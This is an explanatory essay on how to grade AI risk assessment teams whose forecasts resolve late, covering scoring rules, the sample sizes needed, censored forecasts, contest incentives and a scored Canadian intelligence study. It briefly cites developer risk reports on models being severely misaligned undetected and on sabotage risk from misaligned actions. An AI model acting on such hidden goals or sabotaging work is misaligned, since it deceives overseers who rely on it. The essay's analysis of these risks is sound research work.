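# Judging AI risk assessment teams when their predictions cannot be scored for years

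## What AI risk assessment teams claim, and why the claims are hard to grade

AI risk assessment teams estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, and how severe that harm would be. The harms range from cyberattacks and biological weapons built with an AI system's help to humans losing control of AI systems. The teams report their estimates to decision-makers such as ministers, generals and company executives. Governments, intelligence agencies, AI developers and forecasting institutes all employ such teams.

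Graders can judge a weather forecaster by a record of thousands of forecasts, each checked a day later. A team that estimates the probability of a catastrophe in the 2030s has no such record, and won't have one before the people relying on it have to make their decisions. Graders can use substitutes, such as reviewing the team's method, testing the team on short-range questions or comparing its forecasts with those of other forecasters, but each of these can mislead.

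### Who makes the claims

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. It found that the length of hacking tasks models could finish unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI added that the report "should not be read as a forecast". Many readers probably extrapolated from it anyway, and their estimates would have been too low, because AISI reported in May 2026 that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had beaten its earlier trend.

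Intelligence agencies mostly work in secret, but the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) publishes an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment. The March 2026 edition deals mainly with the year ahead and has about a page on AI. In it, the agencies judge that China is the most capable competitor to the United States in AI and aims to take the lead by 2030.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed assessments of any developer. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend) on eight numbered claims. The third is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing.

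Forecasting institutes collect probabilities from many people. For example, in November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a study of expert views on AI's abilities, adoption and impact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole field by researchers at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, includes the panel. Numerical forecasts are the only output described so far that a grader could put straight into a scoring formula. The rest consists of measurements, arguments and verbal judgments.

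### An invented team

An invented team, called the example unit, illustrates the difficulties a grader faces. On 1 January 2027, the unit reports three judgments to its government.

- **A.** There is a 70% chance that some AI system will pass a set score on a named benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) within the year.
- **B.** There is a 3% chance each year of an AI-caused disaster that kills more than a million people. A rival unit says 0.1%.
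- **C.** A security rule for AI developers would halve the chance that a state steals a leading model by 2030.

A grader would like more judgments like A, because everyone will know the answer by the end of December. The government probably cares far more about B and C. Judgment C is closely related to a policy now being proposed. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a proposed change to a US defence bill, would have the Pentagon prepare strategies to keep hostile states from accessing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

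### Five reasons a claim resists grading

A claim can be hard to grade because it resolves late, depends on a condition that may never hold, concerns a rare event, may prevent the harm it describes, or is worded too vaguely. Many claims about AI have several of these problems at once.

The most obvious difficulty is the wait for a forecast to resolve, that is, for people to learn whether the predicted event happened. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour it was 2116, which is beyond the lifetimes of the people who answered. Forecasts of only a few years can also resolve too late to be useful. As of early 2026, some leaders of AI laboratories expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive within one to four years.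 If they are right, people will find out only when AGI arrives, too late for the result to help anyone decide whom to believe.

A conditional claim may never resolve. The sixth claim in Anthropic's argument is that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment that pervades a model. But the third claim is that the severe form of such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. If the third claim is right, the sixth may never be properly tested. Judgment C has the same problem, because the government will either adopt the security rule or not, and nobody will observe the theft rate under the option it rejects. The claims most useful to officials are therefore among the hardest to grade. Sarma and colleagues urge forecasters to produce more conditional claims, because an official who is told that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether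 any particular action would change that chance.

Rare events give graders little data. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that analysts trying to estimate the risk of losing control of AI have no relevant historical record to work from. Waiting adds little evidence, even over a decade. If the true risk of the disaster in judgment B is 3% a year, the probability of ten years without it is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%. If the risk is 0.1% a year, that probability is about 99%. Ten years without the disaster would therefore favour the rival unit's estimate only slightly, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of thirty.

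A warning can also become harder to grade when it leads to precautions. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a safety document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released the public version with safeguards against that use. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the danger may have been small all along.

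Vague wording also makes claims hard to grade. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The direction of that change and the reason for it are informative. But the company might have moved from 0.01% to 0.1%, or from 1% to 5%, and no later event could show that "low" was the wrong word. The U.S. Intelligence Community's statement that AI's impact on all industries "will increase during the coming years" is even vaguer.

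Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer state a risk as a probability distribution or as a single word like "moderate". Using words is defensible because a number can suggest precision that nobody has, and Ziosi and colleagues cite research on how risk scores mislead people who use them to compare different kinds of danger or divide up a budget. The drawback of words is that a team that never gives a number can never turn out to be badly wrong.

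A forecast with a number attached is still vague if the event is loosely defined. Judgment B, for example, leaves unclear whether a pandemic would count as AI-caused if the attacker had asked a chatbot for advice on one step out of twenty. The example unit's estimate and its rival's differ by a factor of thirty, perhaps partly because they treat such cases differently.

### The RAND study of AGI forecasts

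Sarma and colleagues examined how much these obstacles matter in practice for forecasts of AGI, which they define as AI that can do most paid work, across many fields, at least as well as people. They reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, and models that project progress from trends in computing power. All three kinds of forecast had moved towards earlier dates over the previous five years. The team treats the direction of this shift as meaningful but puts little trust in any specific date.

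Their main reason is that AGI has not arrived, so no forecast of its arrival date has been proved right, and no forecaster has a track record on that question. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 older predictions and found expert forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Most of those predictions were informal guesses with vague targets, so they are weak evidence about what a careful modern team could do, but they give no reason to trust expertise alone.

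Sarma and colleagues at RAND doubt that forecasting skill on other questions carries over easily to AGI, so a team's good record elsewhere may not justify more trust in its AGI forecasts. A person may be well calibrated (events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time) on precise, short-term questions, such as whether an AI system will score above 90% on a particular test by 2025. The same person may be poorly calibrated on a long-term, loosely defined question such as when machines will reach human-level general intelligence. The researchers give no figure for how much skill carries over, so a good record on short-term questions could still be strong or very weak evidence of skill at forecasting AGI.

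The same gap makes it hard to choose whom to ask. AI researchers know the technology but may have no special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, have that skill but may know less about the technology. According to Sarma and colleagues, there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

Some problems with forecasts are visible before the outcomes are known. The survey median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey one year before. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. New evidence can justify a large revision, so these shifts don't prove that the respondents reasoned badly, but anyone who had built a plan around the previous survey's median would have had to redo it within a year. Within a single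 survey, framing the same question differently could move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

The RAND study synthesizes existing work and presents no new data. Large language models drafted most of the text, with human researchers directing and checking it. These limits do little to weaken its points about track records, which follow from the fact that the event hasn't happened.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that officials should treat AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and spend less effort debating exact probabilities. They argue that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. That seems right for deciding whether to have a plan, but it helps less with deciding how much to spend on one. At 3% a year, judgment B implies an average of at least 30,000 deaths annually, while the rival's 0.1% implies at least 1,000. A finance ministry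 choosing between those figures has good reason to ask which unit has the better judgment.

### What a grade measures

A useful grade must be both reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater grading again, give the same grade. Validity is the degree to which a grade measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case good judgment about risk. Grading teams by the number of footnotes in their reports would be almost perfectly reliable but have hardly any validity.

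Sarma and colleagues rate several signals of AI progress for "robustness", by which they mean how consistent and independent each signal is. They rate growth in computing power high and specific AGI dates low. They explain that the rating does not cover how accurately a signal predicts a date, but a hurried reader could easily take "high" to mean that extrapolating from computing power gives the right year.

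Graders can grade outcomes, by comparing a claim with what later happened, or method, by examining what evidence the team used, which alternatives it considered, and whether its conclusion follows. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on risk assessment techniques, IEC 31010, calls for both independent review of a risk analysis and comparison of predicted with actual outcomes.

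Outcome grading has the better claim to validity, since people mostly want a risk team to be right about the world. But a single outcome depends mostly on luck. If 70% is exactly the right probability for judgment A, the event still has a 30% chance of not happening, and if it doesn't happen, a careless grader will mark the unit down. Scoring formulas such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, become informative only over many forecasts. The outcomes for judgments B and C won't be known for years.

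Reviewers can grade a report's method on the day of publication, even if its claims never resolve. But a report can cite its sources, weigh alternatives and state its uncertainty and still be wrong about the most important question, while a blunt guess from someone with good instincts can be right. Before relying on method grades, readers need evidence that teams with higher grades are right more often, and that two competent reviewers would give the same grades.

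### Forecasts, reports and teams

A report is also harder to grade than a single forecast. Grading judgment A takes only a probability and an outcome, but a report contains many claims and leaves others out. In April 2026, within weeks of the US threat assessment's release, a reviewer in The National Interest (2026) gave the assessment's treatment of cyber threats "a strong grade" but complained that it hedged on the most pressing dangers, including the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis. No outcomes were known yet, so the reviewer was judging focus and reasoning. AI developers' reports now get similar reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assesses one part of Anthropic's August report. A reviewer of the example unit's report would want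 to know what evidence supports the 3% in judgment B, and whether the unit explained why its rival's figure is so much lower.

Grading a team involves still more, including the dangers it never mentioned and whether it was working on the right questions. People already make such judgments. For example, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Harrigan's amendment would make this kind of grading formal. It would set up a cell of analysts at the Pentagon to produce classified assessments of rival states' military AI at least once a year, and would give officials 180 days to send Congress "measurable performance benchmarks" for this and the programme's other duties. Officials would then have to explain every benchmark they missed. The amendment doesn't specify what the benchmarks should be. On-time delivery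 would be easy to check, but the cell could meet that benchmark every year even if its assessments were wrong.

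## How scoring rules work and how many outcomes they need

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and a known outcome into a grade. The most common one is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s. It equals (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some authors double the score or flip its sign, so published scores may not be on the same scale.

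The main alternative, the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In the version used here, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is again better. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome 100% scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores 0.69, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

For judgment A, its 70% forecast about a benchmark, the example unit will receive one of these grades at the end of December:

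| Forecast | Brier, if a system passes | Brier, if none passes | Logarithmic, if a system passes | Logarithmic, if none passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit's 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| A shrug of 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

### Why honest reports score best

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best grade when they report what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. The expected score is

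q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reported probability affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this proof to justify scoring AI forecasting agents this way. For the logarithmic score, setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero also gives p = q.

Some reasonable-looking formulas fail this test, such as the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports p expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. A subtler failure is a gambling-style score that seismologists used to rank earthquake models. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, showed that it is improper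 whenever three or more models compete. It gives an advantage to models that depart from the average of the others, even over a model that has the true probability.

The algebra also separates skill from luck. If q is the true probability, (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, and q(1 − q) is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster expects. Nobody knows q outside a simulation, so graders have to estimate the error from many outcomes.

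### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

Given many forecasts, a grader can group them by stated probability and split the average Brier score into three parts:

average Brier score = difficulty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Difficulty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of all the events that happened. It depends only on the questions. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the frequency of events in that group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and f, and more of it is better. (Many statisticians call the miscalibration term "reliability", which has nothing to do with agreement between raters.)

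Suppose a team makes 50 forecasts at 80%, of which 35 come true, and 50 at 20%, of which 15 come true. Half of the events happened, so difficulty is 0.25. Both groups are off by 10 percentage points, so miscalibration is 0.01. The groups' frequencies, 70% and 30%, are each 20 points from the overall 50%, so discrimination is 0.04. The average score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.22. If the team had forecast 70% and 30% instead, it would have scored 0.21.

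Calibration alone is a poor measure of forecasting skill. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest is worse calibrated but far more informative. The Brier score correctly favors the second forecaster, whose total penalty over the 100 questions is 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the first.

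*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster who separates events from non-events well can get a good total score while being overconfident. This poor calibration matters to an official who multiplies a probability by a cost, because the official needs the probability itself to be accurate.

Splitting a score into calibration and discrimination works best on repeated questions of one kind, such as daily rain. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) notes that when the questions mix elections, wars and share prices, both figures depend on which answer is arbitrarily treated as the first option. An AI risk team's questions are usually mixed in this way.

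### How many outcomes it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Suppose every event in a contest has a true probability of 50% and one forecaster always says 60%. This error worsens the forecaster's average score by (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01. But the score on any single question is either 0.16 or 0.36, so luck moves it up or down by 0.1, ten times the effect of the error. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that this forecaster has about a 16% chance of beating someone who knows every true probability after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400.

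Other estimates are similar. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider a forecaster whose probabilities typically differ from a prediction market's by 15 points. It takes about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average advantage of 0.02 over the market, and about 1,400 to detect an advantage of 0.01. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) used simulations based on a real contest with 64 matches. Even if the winner's probabilities had all been exactly true, they would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of coming first. A risk team that published two resolvable forecasts a month would take more than fourteen years to publish 350.

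Having more contestants makes this worse. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical answers and so got nearly identical scores, and one of the many weaker forecasters usually beat them by luck. Aldous assumed that contestants make independent errors but concedes that this is unrealistic, because people reading the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. The effect may well be weaker in real contests.

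### Grading judgment B against its rival

Judgment B put the yearly chance of an AI-caused disaster at 3%, and the rival unit put it at 0.1%. The most direct way to compare the two units is by the probability each assigned to what happened.

- A year without a disaster had a probability of 0.97 according to the unit and 0.999 according to its rival. It favours the rival by 0.999/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1.
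- For evidence of 20 to 1, the rival needs n quiet years such that (0.999/0.97)ⁿ = 20. That gives n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.97) = 2.996/0.0295, or about 102 years.
- A single disaster favours the unit by 0.03/0.001, or 30 to 1, which outweighs about 115 quiet years.

If the 3% annual estimate is right, there is an even chance of a disaster within 23 years and only about a 4% chance of 102 years without one, so the evidence that the unit was right would come from the disaster itself.

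The Brier score is slower still. In a quiet year the unit scores 0.03² = 0.0009 and its rival scores 0.001² = 0.000001, so the rival gains 0.000899. In a disaster year the unit scores 0.97² = 0.9409 and its rival 0.999² = 0.9980, so the unit gains 0.0571. If 3% is the true risk, the unit's average gain per year is

0.03 × 0.0571 − 0.97 × 0.000899 = 0.00084,

which is the squared gap between the forecasts, 0.029². The standard deviation of the yearly gain, a measure of how much luck moves it, follows from a formula that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive: 2 × 0.029 × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.0099. Luck in a single year is therefore about twelve times as large as the better unit's advantage. Over n years the standard error of the average gain is 0.0099/√n. The advantage reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when

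n = (2 × 0.0099 / 0.00084)², or roughly 550 yearly outcomes.

Those 550 years would include about 17 disasters, each killing more than a million people.

This shortcut assumes that luck follows a bell curve, which is a bad assumption for very rare events. Serafini and colleagues instead compute the range of true frequencies that fits the data, and prefer a forecast only if it does better across the whole range. In one of their examples, one earthquake model gives each of 10,000 cells a 0.1% probability of an earthquake, and another gives each cell a third of that. The higher forecast wins if more than 12 cells have earthquakes, the lower wins if fewer than two do, and neither is preferred if the count is in between. For judgment B, the method would require about 240 quiet years to prefer the rival under the Brier score. That is more than 102 because the method doesn't assume that one of the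 two units has exactly the right number.

### Small probabilities and the logarithmic score

The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities because it depends on the absolute gap between the forecast and the true probability. Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 3% worsens the expected score by 0.00084, the same amount as forecasting 52.9% when the true probability is 50%. The second error would hardly matter to a finance ministry, but the first understates expected deaths by a factor of thirty.

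The Brier score can even rank two risk estimates in the wrong order. If the true risk in judgment B were 1.5%, the unit's estimate of 3% would be too high by a factor of two, and its rival's estimate of 0.1% would be too low by a factor of fifteen. The rival would still have the better expected Brier score, because its estimate is 1.4 percentage points from the truth and the unit's is 1.5 points away. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives a starker example in which an event happens one time in ten and a forecast of 0% beats a forecast of 25%. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should abandon the score. That seems too strong for questions like judgment A, where the two rules usually agree, but the ranking problem is a serious objection to using the Brier score for catastrophic risks.

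Averaging scores across questions with even odds and questions about rare events hides skill at predicting the rare events. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the 50% questions averages about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, because lower scores are better.

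The logarithmic score depends on ratios. If the disaster happens, the unit's penalty is 3.5 and its rival's is 6.9. In a quiet year, the unit's penalty is 0.030 and the rival's is 0.001. As *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains, the sum of these penalties measures the probability the forecaster gave to the whole run of outcomes, provided the events are independent. After 102 quiet years the two totals differ by 3.0, which is the logarithm of the evidence ratio of 20 calculated above. If the true yearly probability is 3%, the unit needs about 250 yearly outcomes to lead by two standard errors, which is fewer than the 550 needed with the Brier score but still too many to help anyone in office.

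Under logarithmic scoring, a few events can dominate the total. A forecaster who says 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset. When MacKay's university department switched its football contest to logarithmic scores, some players gambled everything near the end and finished with infinite penalties. Errors in recording outcomes also matter more under this rule. Paleka and colleagues show that if a constant share of questions is resolved incorrectly, forecasters can score better by moving extreme probabilities towards the middle than by reporting their beliefs.

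Different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). A grader should therefore choose the rule before the outcomes arrive. For judgments like B, the logarithmic score looks like the better choice, with a ban on forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

### Scoring a long forecast year by year

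Graders can start scoring a forecast of an event's date before the event happens. Medical statisticians face the same task when patients are still alive at the end of a study. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) cuts the forecast off at the same date as the observations and applies an ordinary proper scoring rule to what remains. Under the logarithmic score, if the event hasn't happened by that date, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to it not happening by then.

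Suppose one team gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2028 and another gave 10%. If 2028 ends without AGI, their penalties are −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Their forecasts for later years are not yet scored, so a team that expects AGI in 2035 can have the same score as a team that expects it never to arrive. The method provides evidence earlier, but the total amount of evidence stays the same. For judgment B, the example unit's penalty after a decade without the event is 0.30 whether the grader scores the decade once or adds up ten yearly penalties of 0.030. The method also assumes that the cut-off date is unrelated to when the event would happen.

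Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, proved that graders working with a cut-off date can still score a forecast's median and ranges properly, but not its average date, which depends on what happens after the cut-off. If the cut-off is the end of 2030 and AGI hasn't arrived by then, a grader can mark down a team whose median was 2027, but teams with medians of 2035 and 2060 would still be tied.

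Careless averaging over time can also make a proper scoring rule improper. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question stayed open. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) gives the example of a question that has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score, but if it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. During those two weeks, the forecaster therefore minimises 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p², so someone who believes the chance is 10% does best by reporting 74%. Judgment B has the same structure, because a disaster would close the question early.

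Weighting the score by the share of the planned period that has passed fixes this flaw. Good Judgment's staff told Sempere and Lawsen that they already knew about it and had raised it during a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted to keep it.

### Scores on different question sets

A team's average score depends heavily on which questions it was asked. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency averages 0.25. Where it rains on one day in ten, the same method averages 0.09. A skilled forecaster in the wet place could easily score worse than someone in the dry place who only states the long-run frequency. MacKay points out that dividing each score by the local baseline to correct for this also rescales the differences due to skill, and concludes that no fair comparison exists between contests on different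 sets of events.

Forecasters who choose their own questions can exploit this. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even when they know the probability exactly. A risk team with that average should expect to worsen it by publishing judgment A, which has an expected score of 0.21 if 70% is right. An official who rewards low averages will get many forecasts on questions whose answers are already obvious.

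Comparisons are much fairer when everyone answers the same questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) controls for difficulty by subtracting the score of the crowd's median forecast on each question. Until March 2026, the official score of ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, subtracted an estimate of each question's difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that ForecastBench then moved to an index based on the same adjustment. Such corrections need many forecasters, but specialised questions about AI risk may attract only two or three teams.

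### Questions that share a cause

The sample sizes above assume that outcomes are independent. Twenty questions about whether AI systems will pass twenty benchmarks this year may all depend on whether one company releases its next model in time. If every pair of results has a correlation of r, then n questions provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 questions provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones.

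Correlated questions also favour forecasters who gamble. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who faces many questions about US politics in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners of the presidential election, while a gambler assumes one winner and answers every question accordingly, which gives roughly even odds of a very good score or a very bad one. With many contestants, the top scorers will probably include gamblers who guessed right. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends questions that are as uncorrelated as possible. Where that is impractical, testing forecasters over several separate periods helps, because a gambler has to be lucky in each one.

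### Prizes for the top rank

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters care about their expected score. When only the top places win something, a forecaster needs an unusually good score, and exaggerating makes one more likely. In simulations by Sempere and Lawsen, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities faced a field of 30 on five questions. That forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers, 16.2% with one answer distorted, and 17.3% with two distorted. The gain from distorting a single answer largely disappeared once there were more than about ten questions. Real contestants also distort their answers. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning".

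A government could create the same incentive by renewing only the best-scoring risk team's contract, or by paying a bonus to any team that beats a threshold. MacKay notes that a bonus has to be proportional to the score to keep forecasters honest. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can guarantee honest forecasts, but a suitably designed lottery can, if better scores bring better odds of winning. The drawback is that the best forecaster sometimes loses.

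Ranking teams against one another also discourages them from sharing what they know. A forecasting tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes drew few forecasts in its first round, and its organisers then began to require written comments. One leading forecaster on Metaculus, the host site, admitted to commenting less because keeping quiet was to their advantage. For teams that are supposed to warn a government, withheld information could be a worse problem than a few inflated probabilities.

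### Why judgment C cannot enter the formula

Every calculation so far needs a probability and an outcome. In judgment C, the unit claims that a security rule would halve the chance of a model theft. Suppose it puts that chance at 20% without the rule and 10% with it. A sceptical rival says the rule is useless and puts the chance at 10% either way. The government adopts the rule, and no theft occurs. The unit and the sceptic both get a Brier score of 0.1² = 0.01. If a theft had occurred, both would have scored 0.81.

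The two teams disagree only about what would have happened without the rule, and that case has no outcome x to score. If the government rejects the rule instead, the teams' 20% and 10% get different grades, but those grades concern the risk without the rule and don't show whether the rule would have helped. Neither waiting longer nor switching to the logarithmic score changes this.

Officials could test the claim by applying the rule to a random half of a large group of developers and comparing the two halves' theft rates. They would need about 200 developers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% at the usual statistical threshold, but only a handful of companies develop leading models.

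## What intelligence agencies learned when their forecasts were scored

It takes hundreds of resolved questions to tell two good forecasters apart, and hardly any team that advises a government has kept records on that scale. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from one exception, a small Canadian intelligence division, and found them far better than earlier research on political experts would suggest. Researchers have since argued about why the division did so well and how American intelligence compares.

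### How the Canadian study worked

The division covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior officials across the Canadian government. Fifteen analysts worked there during the study period, from March 2005 to December 2011. Alan Barnes directed the division. David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, joined the study later to do the statistics.

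Barnes had given the analysts a fixed set of phrases for likelihood, each tied to a number. Mandel explained in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The scale had nine values: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100%. Analysts wrote the numbers in internal drafts, partly to remind themselves what the words meant, but the finished reports contained only the words. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

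One analyst drafted each forecast, a manager reviewed it, and colleagues often commented, so the scores measure the division's output more than any one person's skill.

Two subject experts from outside the division decided which events had happened. They judged separate batches of forecasts, except for 50 that both of them judged, and they agreed on 90% of those. Outside judges were important because Barnes, who co-wrote the study, ran the division. However, Barnes classified the analysts as junior or senior and reviewed the difficulty ratings, so the comparisons that use those labels are less independent.

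Most of the division's judgments never received a score:

| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number attached | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts by single analysts, with complete data | 1,514 |

The first cut removed explanations of past or current events (25% of all judgments) and conditional forecasts (15%). The second removed forecasts with words like "could" or "might", because the division considered them too imprecise to be given a number. The third removed forecasts whose outcome the experts couldn't determine, usually because the event was loosely described.

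### Accurate but underconfident

The average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who always stated the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination lowered that score by 0.182, and their miscalibration raised it by only 0.016. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Few of the forecasts were between 40% and 60%, so their good calibration didn't come from hedging.

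The excluded forecasts could have been the bad ones, so Mandel and Barnes ran two checks. They gave the ambiguous outcomes partial credit, which raised the average score to 0.090. Separately, they treated every forecast without a number as a 50% forecast, which raised it to 0.097. Both figures are still good, though the second depends on the assumption that "might" means 50%.

Mandel and Barnes compared groups of analysts on discrimination, which is roughly the chance that they gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guesswork scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Senior analysts scored 0.951 and junior analysts 0.909. Scores were also higher for easier forecasts (0.966) than for harder ones (0.913). Neither the importance of the forecast nor its time frame made a significant difference.

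The analysts' main flaw was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The problem was worse for harder forecasts and for those important to policy. In most experiments, people instead become overconfident when questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts grow cautious when they have to defend a difficult call to managers and sceptical readers. This seems plausible, but the study had no comparison group of analysts without those pressures.

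A consistent bias is fairly easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes found a formula that moves each probability away from 50%, so 75% becomes about 92%. It cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They tuned the formula on the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They advise other organisations not to copy it without studying their own forecasting record.

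Applying the correction to AI risk would be dangerous because it would turn every warning of a 10% chance of catastrophe into a 0% chance. When Mandel and Barnes converted the corrected forecasts back to the division's nine-point scale, 10% became 0% and 90% became 100%.

### Whether the questions were easy

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists who study forecasting, doubted that the Canadian result showed much about intelligence analysts in general. Tetlock's earlier research had found political experts to be poor forecasters, but those experts often looked five or more years ahead and answered anonymously. According to *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), 59% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year.

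Tetlock and Mellers also noted that over half of the forecasts earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. The Canadian raters had classed 55% of the questions as "harder", but they did so after the outcomes were known, when a surprising event can look obvious. Tetlock and Mellers also asked what these questions were harder than. The two had won a forecasting tournament in which the best teams reached similar scores over similar time frames, so the Canadian analysts may have been good but not exceptional.

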